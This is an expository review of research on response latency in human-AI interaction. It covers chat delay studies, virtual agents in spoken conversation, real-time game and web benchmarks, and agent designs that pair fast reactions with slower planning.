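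Batch review takes place after the agent has acted, so it suits changes to a file, which the developer can reverse, but not an email to a customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends matching the kind of oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. The recommended approach combines approval at set points with monitoring, batch review and help from AI, and allows agents that have proved reliable to work with fewer approvals.

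### Waiting for the first words

A coding agent has to wait for the developer's approvals, and it is also slow enough to keep the developer waiting. With a chat assistant, the wait for an answer is often the only delay a person notices.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested how this wait affects people's opinion of the answers. Their 240 participants used an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for either creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, or advice, such as weighing up a job offer. Depending on their group, participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first words of each answer, and the rest followed at the same speed for everyone.

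| Wait for the first words | Thoughtfulness of answers, out of 7 | Share who noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | About 27% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | About 66% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | About 82% |

People rated the quickest answers less thoughtful than those that took 9 or 20 seconds, although the same model produced them all. They also rated the quickest answers less useful than the 9-second ones (6.19 against 6.44), but usefulness ratings at 20 seconds didn't differ reliably from either. The wait had no reliable effect on trust, workload or the number of messages people sent.

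About 31% of the people who noticed a delay believed the assistant was thinking or processing. Others wondered whether their internet connection had failed, especially after 20 seconds. The differences in ratings were small. Each person experienced only one delay, so nobody could compare a fast assistant with a slow one.

These ratings measure how good participants thought the answers were, not how much control they felt. A participant could have thought an answer excellent while feeling little influence over it. Didion's experiments measured felt control, but only over intervals of less than a second. We can't tell from either result whether a 20-second wait makes people feel less in control of a chat assistant.

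Tan and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately slow some answers, but warn that this could deceive people into thinking the system has reasoned more carefully. The risk resembles the one in Aoyagi's virtual-reality experiment, where a misleading display made people feel better about their performance. A delay that doesn't come from the machine's processing wastes the user's time to make the same answer seem better.

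### Delay in spoken conversation

People are less patient when they talk to a machine aloud. For *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people wear virtual-reality headsets and speak with nine characters, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. A language model wrote the characters' replies, which came after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds.

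Participants found the characters less responsive with each increase in delay. When replies took 6.5 seconds rather than 1.5 seconds, participants also felt less engaged and more uncomfortable, and thought the characters were less competent. For their least favourite character, 33 of the 54 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds to reply. About 18 would have if the delay had made no difference.

In some conversations, the character filled the gap by touching its chin or head and saying something like "Hmm, let's see". This made the replies seem quicker at the two longer delays but didn't reliably improve any other rating. A loading icon with a sound had no reliable benefit. Like acknowledging a command, giving a signal during the wait seems to ease the wait without making up for a late result.

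These findings don't necessarily contradict Tan's. The gap between speakers in ordinary conversation averages less than a second, so several seconds of silence seems awkward in speech but normal in a written chat. Maslych's participants also experienced all three delays, so they could compare them, and their ratings concerned the characters more than the content of the replies.

A pause in a conversation can also help the model. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) proposes that the model think ahead during idle time, so that it has less thinking left to do when it answers.

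### Tasks that don't wait

A slow reply may annoy someone chatting with a model, but their question stays the same. In a video game or a live auction, the situation may change before the model acts. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) points out that tests that pause until the model responds don't reveal this problem.

Aggarwal and Welleck (*Gym-Anything-RT*, 2026) measured the effect of delay with 100 small computer games that they could run at normal speed, slow down or pause. In one, the player has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best model they tested, received screenshots and played with a mouse and keyboard.

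| Speed of the game | Games GPT-6 Astra passed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

Astra could evidently solve most of the games, but not in time. With the game paused, it passed 58% at its low reasoning setting and 75% at its highest. At normal speed it passed 8% and 9%, so more reasoning helped only when the game was paused. One of the researchers, also seeing the games for the first time, passed 9 of a sample of 20 at normal speed.

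Astra did better when the researchers let it write code, passing 31% of the games at normal speed. In the keyboard game, it wrote a script that found each moving key and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. The model was too slow to act in time, so it specified in advance what a faster program should do. A pilot who relies on an automatic pull-up is in a similar position.

Whether people or machines are slower depends on the task. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models with 27 people on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best model 31.7%. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took at least 2.9 seconds, and this speed helped people in the games. The researchers think people lost time on the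 web tasks because they had to understand unfamiliar rules and detailed instructions, which the models could take in quickly.

Tang and colleagues also separated the effect of long reasoning from that of slow computers. In one version of the test, the clock advanced by one second for every 64 tokens the model produced, a token being a word or part of a word:

delay in seconds = number of tokens ÷ 64

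A model that wrote 320 tokens before acting acted five seconds late, however fast its computers were. Under this rule, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks at its high reasoning setting, compared with 14% when the clock followed its real response time and 70% when the clock stopped for it. Speed alone wasn't enough, though. One model that usually responded in under a second completed only 8% of the tasks in all three of its attempts.

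One remedy is to combine quick reactions with longer planning. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that as games became harder and faster, an agent that did both beat agents that did only one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, built an agent to work alongside people. A simple rule-based program chooses each action immediately, while a language model analyses the partner's behaviour in the background and adjusts the rules. They tested the agent in a cooperative cooking game in which orders expire and meat burns.

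With simple programs as partners, the design greatly affected who did the work. One slow reasoning model did none of the team's work when it had to think before acting, but about 72% when it could think in the background. Similarly, in Space Navigator, a slower agent left more of the routes to the person.

The researchers then had 71 students play with four versions of the agent. All four included the fast rule-based program, so the comparison tested only differences in the language model's reasoning. On one kitchen layout, teams with the full version averaged 161 points, compared with 115 and 120 for teams with two more conventional designs. The gap was smaller on the other layout, where the averages were 112, compared with 99 and 98. The full version did about 60% of the work, while the conventional ones did about half.

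The students didn't seem to mind doing less. On the layout with the larger gap in scores, they most liked a version that did not infer its partner's intentions. It scored slightly lower than the full version but did slightly more of the work, and the researchers suggest that people may prefer a partner who does more.
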